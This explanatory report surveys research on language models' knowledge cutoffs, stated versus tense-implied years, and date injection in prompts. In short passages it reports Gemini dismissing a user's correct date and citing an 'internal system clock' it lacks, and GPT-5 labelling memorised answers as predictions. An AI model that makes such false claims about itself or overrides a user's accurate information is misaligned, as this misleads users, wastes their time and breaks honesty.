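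FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. They include monthly figures such as inflation and mortgage rates, month-end share prices for 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Each fact has a *value question*, in which the model must pick the right answer from a list. For example, the options for US inflation in June 2023 are 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.

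A separate question asks the model to recall the same value but lists each number twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with an admission that the model doesn't know and is guessing. The model picks one of the eight options, and its choice shows both its answer and whether it claims to know that answer.

A model could do well on these questions without remembering anything about the month in question, because economic figures often change little from one month to the next. Choosing the option closest to the previous month's figure would give the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts. Qian and colleagues left those facts out of the accuracy score, which leaves 1,007. The Federal Reserve kept rates unchanged in 78% of the months covered, so they averaged accuracy across increases, decreases and unchanged rates, giving each outcome equal weight. A model that always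 answers "unchanged" then scores one third. With four options for each numerical fact and three for each of the 333 rate decisions, the score from pure guessing is

(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

The table gives the results for the four largest models. "Right when disclaiming" is how often a model correctly answered value questions about facts it said it didn't know.

| Model | Right overall | Claims to know | Right when claiming | Right when disclaiming | Knowledge ends | Claims end |
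|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because the 76% excludes the easy facts and the 38% includes them. The paper's breakdown by period implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the harder facts. Even so, it was right about 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, more than twice the rate expected from guessing.

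A model can apparently identify its cutoff accurately and still misjudge which older facts it has retained. GPT-5 claimed to know almost nothing from after the third quarter of 2024, when its accuracy fell to 33%. When asked for its cutoff, it gave October 2024, a month later than the date OpenAI had published. Its mistakes about what it knew mostly involved individual facts from before the cutoff, especially share prices, which it got right 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the time.

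By Qian and colleagues' measure, Llama-3.3-70B went on claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had dropped to around chance. They defined the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its own level for 2015 to 2020. They defined the end of its claims as the point when it claimed knowledge less than half as often as in those years. When they set both thresholds at a third instead of a half, the gap between the two endpoints was still six or seven quarters for Llama, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six, so GPT-4o's small gap is much less certain than Llama's large one.

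Llama's result also depends on the subject. *LLMLagBench* finds breaks in the same model's knowledge of news at February and September 2023, around two years after its knowledge of financial figures ran out. Training text repeats a company's share price at the end of a given month far less than it repeats a major news story. No single effective cutoff would indicate how reliable Llama is on both subjects.

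The multiple-choice format limits what these results can show. A model may recognise the right share price among four options even if it couldn't have produced it unaided. FinDendro also has no option for being fairly sure. A careful person with a 75% chance of being right about an exact share price might well choose "I do not know", and this could account for some of GPT-5's "I do not know" answers. Qian and colleagues accept that models might behave differently if they could answer freely or give probabilities. They also note that a model can sometimes get the right answer by extending a trend, since their control removes only the simplest version of that strategy.

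A model's claim to know a fact is still some evidence that it does. When Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, all four models were more accurate on those they claimed to know, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 39 for GPT-4o. Two smaller Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but got only 36% or 37% right. The claims are also easy to change. Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date removed almost all of its claims to know and left its accuracy about the same.

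### Why self-reported cutoffs tend to be early

People keep writing about the events of a given month for years afterward. An election, for example, produces a burst of news, followed by court cases, books, academic papers and comparisons with the next election. When a developer collects training text, most of what people will eventually write about the previous few months doesn't exist yet.

Only a small share of the text that will ever appear about a month exists soon after it, and that share grows over time. A model's training text can include only what existed by its cutoff, so coverage gets thinner for months closer to the cutoff. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that half of the text about a month appears within eight months. The training text could then include at most half of the eventual text about the month eight months before the cutoff, and much less about the final month.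 A model that mistook this thinning for the end of its training text would place its cutoff months too early.

The age of the text in real training data fits this account. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year appeared after the word "In" in the two collections used to pre-train OLMo2. The most frequent years were 2008 and 2010, although the model's data ran to 2023. This doesn't prove the account, because the count also depends on which sources the developers chose and how much history those sources contain. The old Wikipedia copies that Cheng and colleagues found would add to the effect by giving a model more text in which an earlier year is the present.

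Models also seem to learn less about the final months of their training data because those months are thinly covered. *FinCutBench* (2026), another test of financial knowledge, found that Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge ended in February 2025. Anthropic gives that month as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff, although the training data continued until July.

An error of two or three years needs a different explanation. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, which is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. A smaller version of GPT-OSS and OpenChat 3.5, a model from another developer, gave the same date, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers. People posted huge numbers of ChatGPT's answers online, many of them mentioning September 2021, so newer models may have learned to repeat it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a model's pre-training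 text contains little better information, because almost everything written about the model appears after that text was collected, while its predecessors are already well documented.

Developers can correct the cutoff date a model reports by including the right one in fine-tuning or in the system prompt. That is probably why GPT-4o and the Llama models report exactly the dates their developers give. But reporting the right date didn't stop Llama from claiming financial knowledge it lacked.

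The gap between stated and effective cutoffs has narrowed for some newer models. In *FinCutBench*, Claude Haiku 5.5's measured knowledge ended in June 2026, matching both dates Anthropic gives. Gemini's stated and measured cutoffs were both March 2026. Developers can therefore overcome thin coverage of the final months, perhaps by adding extra recent text, much as the Pile's builders repeated their newest copy of Wikipedia. For two OpenAI models, though, measured knowledge ran to June 2026, four months past one model's stated cutoff and two months past the other's. If either model relied on its stated cutoff, it would treat events it had learned about as falling after its knowledge ended.

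## Why does a model's choice of tense not follow the date it states?

A model can answer "What year is it?" correctly and still use verb tenses that fit an earlier year. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the two behaviours separately and found that they come from different stages of training and respond to different methods of updating. Developers usually try to correct a model's sense of the present by giving it the date, which may change its answer without changing its tenses.

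### Two measures of the present

The *tense year* comes from the model's verbs. The researchers gave a model the words "In [year] there", trying one year after another, and recorded the probability of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because "In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled". For a year y, let P(y) be the total probability of the two past verbs and F(y) the total for the other three. The tense year is the first y in the tested range for which

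P(y) < F(y)

In each of 13 models, these five words accounted for over 90% of the probability on average for the years 1950 to 2050, so ignoring all other words loses little.

The *stated year* is the year the model gives when asked directly. The researchers averaged the model's most probable answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and rounded the result to a whole year.

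Suppose a model's training text ends in late 2023 and its system prompt gives the year as 2026. The probabilities below are invented.

| Year in the prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 2023 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 2024 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 2025 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

The past verbs still lead for 2023 but not for 2024, so the tense year is 2024. If the model answers "2026" to eight of the ten direct prompts and "2024" to the other two, the average is 2025.6 and the stated year is 2026. 2025 is then over according to the stated year, but the model will probably continue "In 2025 there" with "is", "are" or "will".

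A verb's tense reveals the assumed present only when the sentence doesn't set a different reference time, in Reichenbach's sense. "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there" should continue with "were" whatever the current date, because the sentence describes 2027 from the standpoint of 2030.

The switch from past to present or future tense also appeared with six other openings, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically". A further check used twelve sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]" and its present-tense version. The probabilities of both versions rose as the year approached the training cutoff and dropped sharply there. This is weaker evidence because the pattern may reflect how often training text mentions each year rather than which tense goes with it.

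### Where each year comes from

The tense year forms in pre-training. In 13 base models, which had only been pre-trained, it was on average 10 months from the end of the training data. Four models matched the year of their cutoff, eight were one or two years early, and one was a year late. Tense years tend to be early, as self-reported cutoffs do, and thin coverage of the last months of training text could explain both. Adding the month to the test, "In [year] [month] there", reduced the average error only to nine months. This version placed one model, OLMo2-7B, in January 2029, five years after its data ended.

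Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo2 models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could compare the models' verbs with the text they were trained on. OLMo2 is pre-trained first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, higher-quality one. The researchers took samples from each and counted how often each verb directly followed "In [year] there", and how often a year and a verb appeared anywhere in the same sentence. Applying the definition of the tense year to these counts gives a tense year for the training text.

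| Source of the tense year | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

All four moved later at the boundary between the stages. Later fine-tuning on instructions left the models' tense years roughly where they were.

At the end of pre-training, OLMo2-1B did not state a consistent year. Its answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it assigned its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, it gave 2023, the most common year in those examples, every time, with an average probability of 60%.

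Fine-tuning could have produced this result by teaching the model to answer questions consistently or by showing it the number 2023 very often. To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B on only the 76% of examples that contained no number of 1000 or more. This model consistently answered 2021, with a probability of 19%. When they instead kept all the examples and shifted the years by a fixed amount, the stated year moved by almost exactly that amount. So learning to follow instructions makes the model's answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

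### How a year becomes a tense

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A direction is one particular way of weighting and adding up those numbers. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched OLMo2-7B for a single direction that carries the information needed to choose a tense. Their test works by swapping:

1. Run the model on "In 1960, there", which leads to "was".
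2. Run it on "In 2040, there", which leads to a present or future verb.
3. Run the 1960 prompt again, but replace its value along the chosen direction with the value from the 2040 prompt.
4. Check whether the model now continues the 1960 prompt with a present or future verb.

An algorithm adjusted the direction on about 20,000 pairs of prompts, and the researchers then tested it on new pairs. They found a direction that worked in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. (OLMo2 splits "2002" into "200" and "2", so this is the final digit.)

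Several controls suggest that the direction is real. A randomly chosen direction scored 14%, which is the share of test pairs whose two prompts called for the same tense. The search found nothing in an untrained copy of the model. Swapping in values from phrases such as "In Amsterdam there" succeeded at most 46% of the time. But swapping in values from numbers in arithmetic, such as the 1953 in "16 * 1850 + 1953 is", succeeded over 90% of the time in some early layers and hardly ever in late ones. The early layers apparently classify anything that looks like a year, and only later layers distinguish dates from other numbers.

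The researchers liken this to the way models recall facts. A model links 1960 with the past tense and 2040 with the future, just as it links Paris with France. If that is right, the model need not store a present date and compare each year with it. The tense year would be the point where the learned links change from past to future, so a new date in the prompt would have no stored date to replace. The swapping experiment can't confirm this last step because its prompts contained no present date.

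Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, suggest why such links might be hard to disturb. They show that regular patterns in how words appear together can give years a smooth, one-dimensional arrangement inside a model. A similar arrangement of the months survived even when they removed every sentence containing two months, because the rest of the text still reflected the same order. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite this to explain why prompts barely move the tense year. The comparison is only an analogy, because removing sentences from the text behind the statistics is very different from adding a date to a prompt.

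The researchers used a cruder method to study the stated year. They blanked out parts of five layers at a time, at one token, and measured how much the probability of the predicted year changed. They used four kinds of prompt, which asked for today's date or the current year, either as a full question or as a label for the model to complete. The tokens and layers that mattered varied between the four kinds. The largest effect often came from the first token, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is.

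This is good evidence that the two years depend on different processes, but weaker evidence that the stated year has no consistent process of its own. The paper reports no search for a single direction behind the stated year, and the four questions vary more in wording than "In [year] there" does. One of the paper's results also suggests that the stated year does have a consistent process. An edit to a smaller model's weights, trained only on prompts ending in "The current year is", changed the answers to questions worded quite differently, so those questions must have something in common inside the model.

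### Attempts to move both years

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways to change the year OLMo2-1B treats as the present. They stated the year in the system prompt, fine-tuned the model on examples with shifted years, and edited its weights directly. In the prompt, they used every year from 1900 to 2250 as a target.

A version of the model fine-tuned with a date in its system prompt gave the right stated year for 94.6% of targets, with an average error of under half a year. Its tense year matched for only 1.7%. Without that special fine-tuning, the prompt still moved the stated year to the target 50.7% of the time, and the tense year 1.4% of the time. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for the same models.)

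The researchers edited the weights with two techniques. They used one that changes a single fact on the phrase "The current year is", and one that changes many associations at once on the links between years and verbs in sentences beginning "In [year] he" or "During [year] they". The table gives the stated year followed by the tense year for each of eight targets.

| Target | Year in the prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit to the stated year | Edit to the tense year |
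|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
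| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each weight edit moved only the year it was designed to move and left the other near 2020 or 2023. Shifted fine-tuning seems to do better, since the tense year followed it to 2029, 2040 and 2050. But the tense year marks only the first switch in tense, so a model could switch at the right year and then return to the past tense for later years.

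The researchers therefore also scored the verbs for every year from 1900 to 2250. They averaged −ln of the probability the model gave to the correct tense, treating the target year as the present. A perfect switch scores 0, and a model that gives both tenses equal probability scores −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. The models fine-tuned toward 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, worse than chance. Only the edits to the tense year, which scored 0.10 or less, produced a clean switch at a new year.

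A developer might correct the tense year by editing the model's weights and the stated year by putting a date in the prompt. The paper does not report testing this combination. It would also be awkward to maintain in a product, because the developer would have to keep editing the weights as the date changes.

In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) shifted the period a model seemed to write from by changing its activations. They took the difference between its activations when it wrote in the persona of an earlier era and those from modern writing, then added that difference as it generated new text. When they pushed the model toward the years 1500 to 1700, it began using "thou" and "hath", and its ideas also shifted toward that period. But the eras last centuries, and the researchers did not measure the tense year or the stated year, so they have not shown that their method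 can move a model from 2023 to 2026.

Tense is fairly easy to control by changing a model's internal activations. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found separate directions for past, present and future in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding one of these directions at every step gave a freely composed sentence the chosen tense 94% to 96% of the time, but at best 73% of the time when the model had to repeat or convert a given sentence. The method changes every verb it is applied to, whatever year the verb refers to. A model that needs "was" for 2025 and "will be" for 2027 in the same answer needs a different boundary between the tenses, which Klerings and colleagues did not try to move.

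### Larger models and realistic dates

The 1.7% figure comes from a model with about a billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind commercial assistants. To see whether size matters, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompting test on OLMo2-7B and on nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its parameter count in billions.

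| Model | Stated year matches target | Tense year matches target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A prompt can move the tense year in some models, though unreliably, and size alone doesn't predict which ones. The researchers conclude that prompting fails across families and sizes, because no model's tense year came close to following the prompt every time, but that is a harsh reading of the last row. Qwen3.5 27B matched the exact year for about 187 of the 351 targets, many of them decades or centuries from its training cutoff. A tense year that never moved would match one target, or 0.3%, which is what the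 smallest Qwen model scored. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, the tense year matched more often than the stated year did. The results don't show what would happen in a leading commercial model.

The choice of targets also makes the problem look worse than it would be in normal use. A product has to move a model's present forward by a year or two, not back to 1900 or on to 2250. Under prompting, OLMo2-1B's tense year always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Its 1.7% success rate amounts to six correct targets, all of which must fall within those twelve years. The prompt therefore put the tense year exactly right for about half the dates near the model's cutoff, which is still poor but much better than the overall 98% failure rate suggests.

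Whole years are also too coarse for ordinary use. A model with a January 2026 cutoff that answers a question in December 2026 needs to treat the November midterms as past. Its tense year could be 2026 on both dates, so that measure would not distinguish "the midterms will decide" from "the midterms decided". The test by month would be more relevant, but the paper applies it only to base models and reports no attempt to change the result with a prompt.

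Real questions also tend to name an event instead of a year. When van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year with an event, the clear switch between tenses disappeared. They tested 29 phrases, including "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. Both sizes of OLMo2 favoured past-tense verbs throughout, even for events well after their cutoff, and fine-tuning strengthened this preference. If assistants did the same in their answers, they would describe pending events as settled, the opposite of the error an early tense year would cause. The phrasing may partly explain the preference for the past tense, because sentences that begin "During the Olympics, there" usually come from accounts written afterwards.

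A related test used prompts about the latest holder of 18 changing titles, such as the most recent Winter Olympics host. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts, and a real but outdated one for 81%. After fine-tuning, the models refused 54% of the time and gave the current answer 25% of the time. The base models' choice of tense therefore implied a later present date than their factual answers did.

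None of these experiments measured tense errors in long answers, where users would see them. An assistant that has the date may reason about it before writing, and a conversation offers many more clues than "In 2025 there". Measuring these errors would require collecting full answers and checking each claim about an event. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, a 2026 paper on training models to answer from a past date, contains a grading rule that could serve as a starting point. The rule accepts that an event was scheduled or expected if people knew this by the chosen date, but rejects any statement that it had already happened. A test of assistants would also need the reverse rule, to catch answers that describe a finished event as upcoming.

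### When the question is about time

Models handle a stated date better when the task directs them to use it. In *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) gave four models passages of dated events with the names removed, and a line such as "Current time: 1905". They then asked the models to rate how close an event was to the current time, from 0 to 1. All four models gave their highest ratings to events at the stated present, and their ratings fell with distance for about 50 years in either direction. Beyond that range, two of the models became erratic.

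The ratings fell faster toward the near future than toward the near past, so an event a few years ahead was rated as further from the present than one equally far in the past. This asymmetry may make little difference in practice, since a rating of closeness does not show whether a model would treat the event as still to come. The task was also much easier than choosing a tense while writing about something else, because the prompt gave both dates and asked the model to compare them.

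A third way of locating a model's present gives different years again. In *The Other Mind* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years from 1525 to 2524. People distinguish recent years more finely than remote ones, so the researchers looked for the stretch in which each model rated neighbouring years least alike. Five models had a fairly clear reference year: 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 and 2020 for two Qwen2.5 models, and 2024 for GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B has a tense year of 2022, twelve years later than the reference year of Llama 3.1 70B.

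These estimates are rough. Li and colleagues warn that other properties of the numbers affect the estimates, and they used 2025 as the reference point for every model in the rest of their analysis. The spread still fits the view that a model has no single internal date that all its behaviour depends on.

### Unfinished events

Even a model whose tenses fit the right year could write that workers had finished a stadium when its training text described them only as building it. Linguists call this distinction between a process and its completion *aspect*. It matters for events with a natural end, such as building a house, but not for activities such as running, since anyone who was running did run.

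In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) tested seven models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 400 short examples. Given "The carpenter was building a gazebo", a model had to say whether "The carpenter built a gazebo" was true, false or unknown. The correct answer is "unknown", but six of the seven answered "true" at least 94% of the time on such examples. When the sentence also described an interruption, such as a storm destroying the frame before the roof was on, models still answered "true" 46% to 75% of the time. Verbs of creation, such as "build", were among the hardest, and verbs of movement toward a goal, such as "cross", were easier.

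A model can have the correct date and still wrongly report an unresolved event as settled. For example, it may have learned correctly that negotiators "were drafting a treaty" but report that they drafted one. Ma and Miyao suggest that training text encourages this mistake because people tend to mention goals when someone achieved them.

Ma and Miyao told the models to think, before answering, of three ways an event might have been interrupted. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on unfinished events then rose from 2% to 97%, but its accuracy on activities fell from 98% to zero, because it no longer inferred that athletes who were running had run. Model size made a clearer difference. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model always answered as if the event had been completed, while the 32-billion-parameter version correctly answered "unknown" for 91% of the unfinished events. The problem may therefore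 be much smaller in today's leading models, which Ma and Miyao did not test.

Models make a similar error with stories. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave seven models stories containing a sentence such as "Lena was running down the stairs" and asked about the statement "Lena not downstairs". The models agreed with it 18% of the time, compared with 71% for human readers. When the story said that Lena "ran" down the stairs, models and people both judged "Lena downstairs" true 88% of the time.

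The two studies treat different answers as correct for an unfinished event. De Langis and colleagues counted it as not completed, while Ma and Miyao counted it as unknown, which is safer for a model whose knowledge stops partway through the event. But a preference for "unknown" can't explain the low score in the stories, because the models chose one of the two non-committal options in only 9% of their answers.

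De Langis and colleagues point out that the same models can readily explain what aspect is. They suggest that models may be good at stating a rule of grammar but bad at applying it, whereas most people apply it without being able to state it. The gap between the year a model states and the year its tense implies looks much the same. In an older and more basic test, reported in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked models whether one event came before another and then whether it came after. Even with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave the same yes-or-no answer to both questions in 27% of cases. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the method is still useful because it can reveal a contradiction without anyone having to know when the events took place.

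## What does putting today's date in the prompt fix?

Developers usually tell a model the present date by having their software write it into the prompt, which is called date injection. This often corrects the year a model states, although van Adrichem and colleagues found that it barely changes the tense year. A model can also use the date to work out which scheduled events have passed, but not how they turned out. Some models have rejected the date as false.

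### How developers supply the date

Claude Opus 5's system prompt, reproduced in English on Anthropic's French web page *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), has a slot for the current date and time, as the Opus 4.7 prompt did. The same sentence gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff, the end of May 2026. Anthropic tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from the present date. The model therefore has both dates and a reason to expect that it has missed things.

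OpenAI's prompt format for its open gpt-oss models uses a shorter form, with one line for the knowledge cutoff and another for the current date. Meta's format for Llama 3.1 has nearly the same two lines. These lines don't include instructions for what the model should do about the gap between the dates.

Google leaves more of this to the developer. For Gemini 3 Flash, Google's *プロンプト設計戦略* ("Prompt design strategies") recommends adding an instruction to follow the supplied date when writing search queries, ending with "Remember it is 2026 this year." Without it, a model that assumes the year is 2024 could search for news from 2024 and treat the results as current. An earlier version of the instruction gave the year as 2025, so a developer who copied it in December 2025 and didn't update it was giving the model the wrong year by January. Software that fills in the current date each time avoids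 this.

Google also recommends telling Gemini 3 Flash that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. This helps only if the date is about right for the subject. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested how much models remembered about past economic outcomes. Two Gemini 2.5 models have the same stated cutoff, but their knowledge of those outcomes ended seven or eight months earlier. A model that relies on its stated cutoff could therefore trust what it learned about the second half of 2024 too much.

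### What happens when nobody supplies a date

A programmer who calls a model directly may not realise that the date is missing from the prompt. *Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling* (2025) compares Gemini's answers about the date in different settings. In one, it correctly gave the date as 6 June 2025. In Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, and through a Python script, it answered that it had no clock and didn't know the date. When the script supplied the current time, Gemini used it correctly.

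"I don't know" is the right answer to a direct question about the date. But a model more often encounters dates during other tasks, where it may assume a year without saying so. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an April 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, a user was working with Gemini 2.5 on a script that output the current date. Gemini's reasoning described 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed the date to a faulty clock on the user's machine.

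The user then told Gemini that it was 3 April 2025. Gemini considered several explanations, judged a typing mistake the most likely, and replied that according to its "internal system clock" the date was 3 April 2024. Gemini had no such clock, and the day and month matched those the user gave, so probably only the year came from its training.

This kind of mistake can waste a programmer's time. Another user in the thread described troubleshooting a Windows administration script because the model kept attributing the problem to a wrong date. The mistakes continued into 2026. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user showed the model a picture of a log from that year, and it treated the log as faulty. A reply suggested stating the date in the prompt.

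One participant in the 2025 thread said that Google's consumer app gave Gemini tools for finding the date, while AI Studio gave it none by default. Another objected that AI Studio had supplied the date until a few days earlier. Either way, the same model could work properly in the app and still fail in a developer's own program.

### Notices about single events

A developer can also put facts from the unseen period into the prompt. Anthropic's prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and that his inauguration took place on 20 January 2025. The software developer Simon Willison explains in a blog post, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026), that without this line the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic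 dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which Willison attributes to the newer model's January 2026 cutoff.

The cutoff can't fully explain why Claude 4.6's prompt had the line. Anthropic gives Opus 4.6's reliable knowledge cutoff as May 2025, four months after the inauguration, so its training text should have covered the event. Anthropic may have kept the line from an older prompt. Paleka and colleagues reported the same fact in the prompt of a model with a November 2024 cutoff. Or Opus 4.6 may still have needed the reminder, because it had learned from years of text in which someone else was president.

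The Opus 5 prompt has a clearer example of a reminder about something from before the cutoff. It tells the model that the eating disorder helpline run by NEDA, a US charity, no longer works and to recommend a different one. NEDA closed the helpline in 2023, but a lot of older text still recommends it.

The same prompt has a longer notice about the suspension of two models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, and suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. All of this happened after Opus 5's training data ended, so the notice gives the dates and tells the model to confirm the suspension if someone asks. Willison (2026) reads the notice as a way to stop Claude from giving wrong answers about the suspension.

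A notice can do more than a date for the event it covers. Anthropic's general rule is that Opus 5 should neither confirm nor deny a claim about events after May 2026 if it can't check the claim by searching. Without the notice, a user asking about the suspension could at best expect the model to say it didn't know. The notice lets the model give the suspension's dates without any retraining.

But this notice covers only one story from the unseen period, and that story is about Anthropic's own products. It doesn't help a user who asks Opus 5 in December 2026 who won the midterms. It also doesn't reach people who use the model through the API.

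How quickly a notice goes out of date depends on its wording. The notice about the suspension uses calendar dates, which stay true, and includes a warning that there may have been further developments. Another passage explains that Anthropic's software sometimes sends a question meant for Fable 5 to Opus 5, and that users may find this confusing because "it's very recent!" That was reasonable in July, when Anthropic published the prompt, but the passage has no date, so a model reading it in December can't tell that the change is months old. The prompt's list of the most recent Claude models also became wrong as soon as Anthropic released another one.

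### What a past date changes

Researchers can test how much a date affects a model's answers by giving it a false date in the past. The model has usually learned what happened after that date, so researchers can check whether the false date stops it from using that knowledge. This matters for financial backtests.

Qian and colleagues tried this with the economic questions in FinDendro. In one version, they asked models to predict US inflation for June 2023. In another, they first told the models to assume it was 31 May 2023 and answer as they would on that date. In both versions, the model had to choose a value and label it as a known outcome or a prediction.

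| Model | Claims to know, no date | Claims to know, past date | Accuracy, no date | Accuracy, past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |

The past date removed most of GPT-4o's and Llama's claims to know, as it did with GPT-5, and changed no model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. When asked to predict, from the standpoint of December 2020, Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, GPT-5 denied knowing it and then picked the exact figure, $55.51. For the period its knowledge covered, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. Its accuracy was only 39% for later months, which it did have to predict.

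GPT-5's denials weren't necessarily dishonest. Someone answering as of May 2023 should say they don't know June's inflation rate, and the instructions asked the model to answer that way. But an investor who trusted the labels would mistake memory for forecasting skill. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know more after receiving the past date, so the instruction doesn't change the labels reliably.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) had more success with instructions to answer as if the model's knowledge ended at an earlier date. One set of questions covered facts that had since changed, such as who was US president in 2022. Another covered the older meanings of words. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The hardest questions were about events that were later disrupted. With a 2018 cutoff, the model should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take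 place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

Three models that answer without extended reasoning succeeded on average 82.5% of the time on the changed facts, 70% on the word meanings and 19.2% on the disrupted events. For word meanings, any shift toward the older meaning counted as a success, however small, so random variation alone could produce a score of around 50%.

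Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the disrupted events. The ranges in the table cover two wordings of the instruction.

| Model | Changed facts | Word meanings | Disrupted events |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84–85% | 67% | 70–72% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89–90% | 57–62% | 48–53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76–82% | 57–58% | 13–15% |
| GPT-4o | 86–87% | 69–75% | 14–20% |

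A follow-up study, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), tested two prompts built around recall. They beat both direct answering and step-by-step prompting, and helped most when the knowledge the model had to ignore was only causally related to the question.

These results are consistent with FinDendro's because the questions differ in which answers are available to the model. Training text about 2022 names Biden as president, so a date can lead the model to one learned answer instead of another. Training text gives only one answer for inflation in June 2023, so to ignore it, GPT-5 would have to choose a value that is probably wrong given its training data. The Olympics question falls between these two cases, because a model can reach the older answer by reasoning about what people expected in 2018.

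### When a date outweighs the data

A date can also change a model's answers by calling up what it has learned about that time. Jia gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data and asked for trading ideas, each with a predicted direction for the market. The months included 11 from crises, such as the crash of 2008, and 36 from the calm years 2013, 2014 and 2017. Jia measured how much more pessimistic each model was about the crises:

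gap = share of pessimistic predictions in crisis months − share in calm months

In one version of the test, Jia kept the real data but shifted the dates by five and a half years, so some data from calm periods carried dates from a crisis. Jia then calculated the gap twice from the same answers, grouping the months first by their false dates and then by their true ones.

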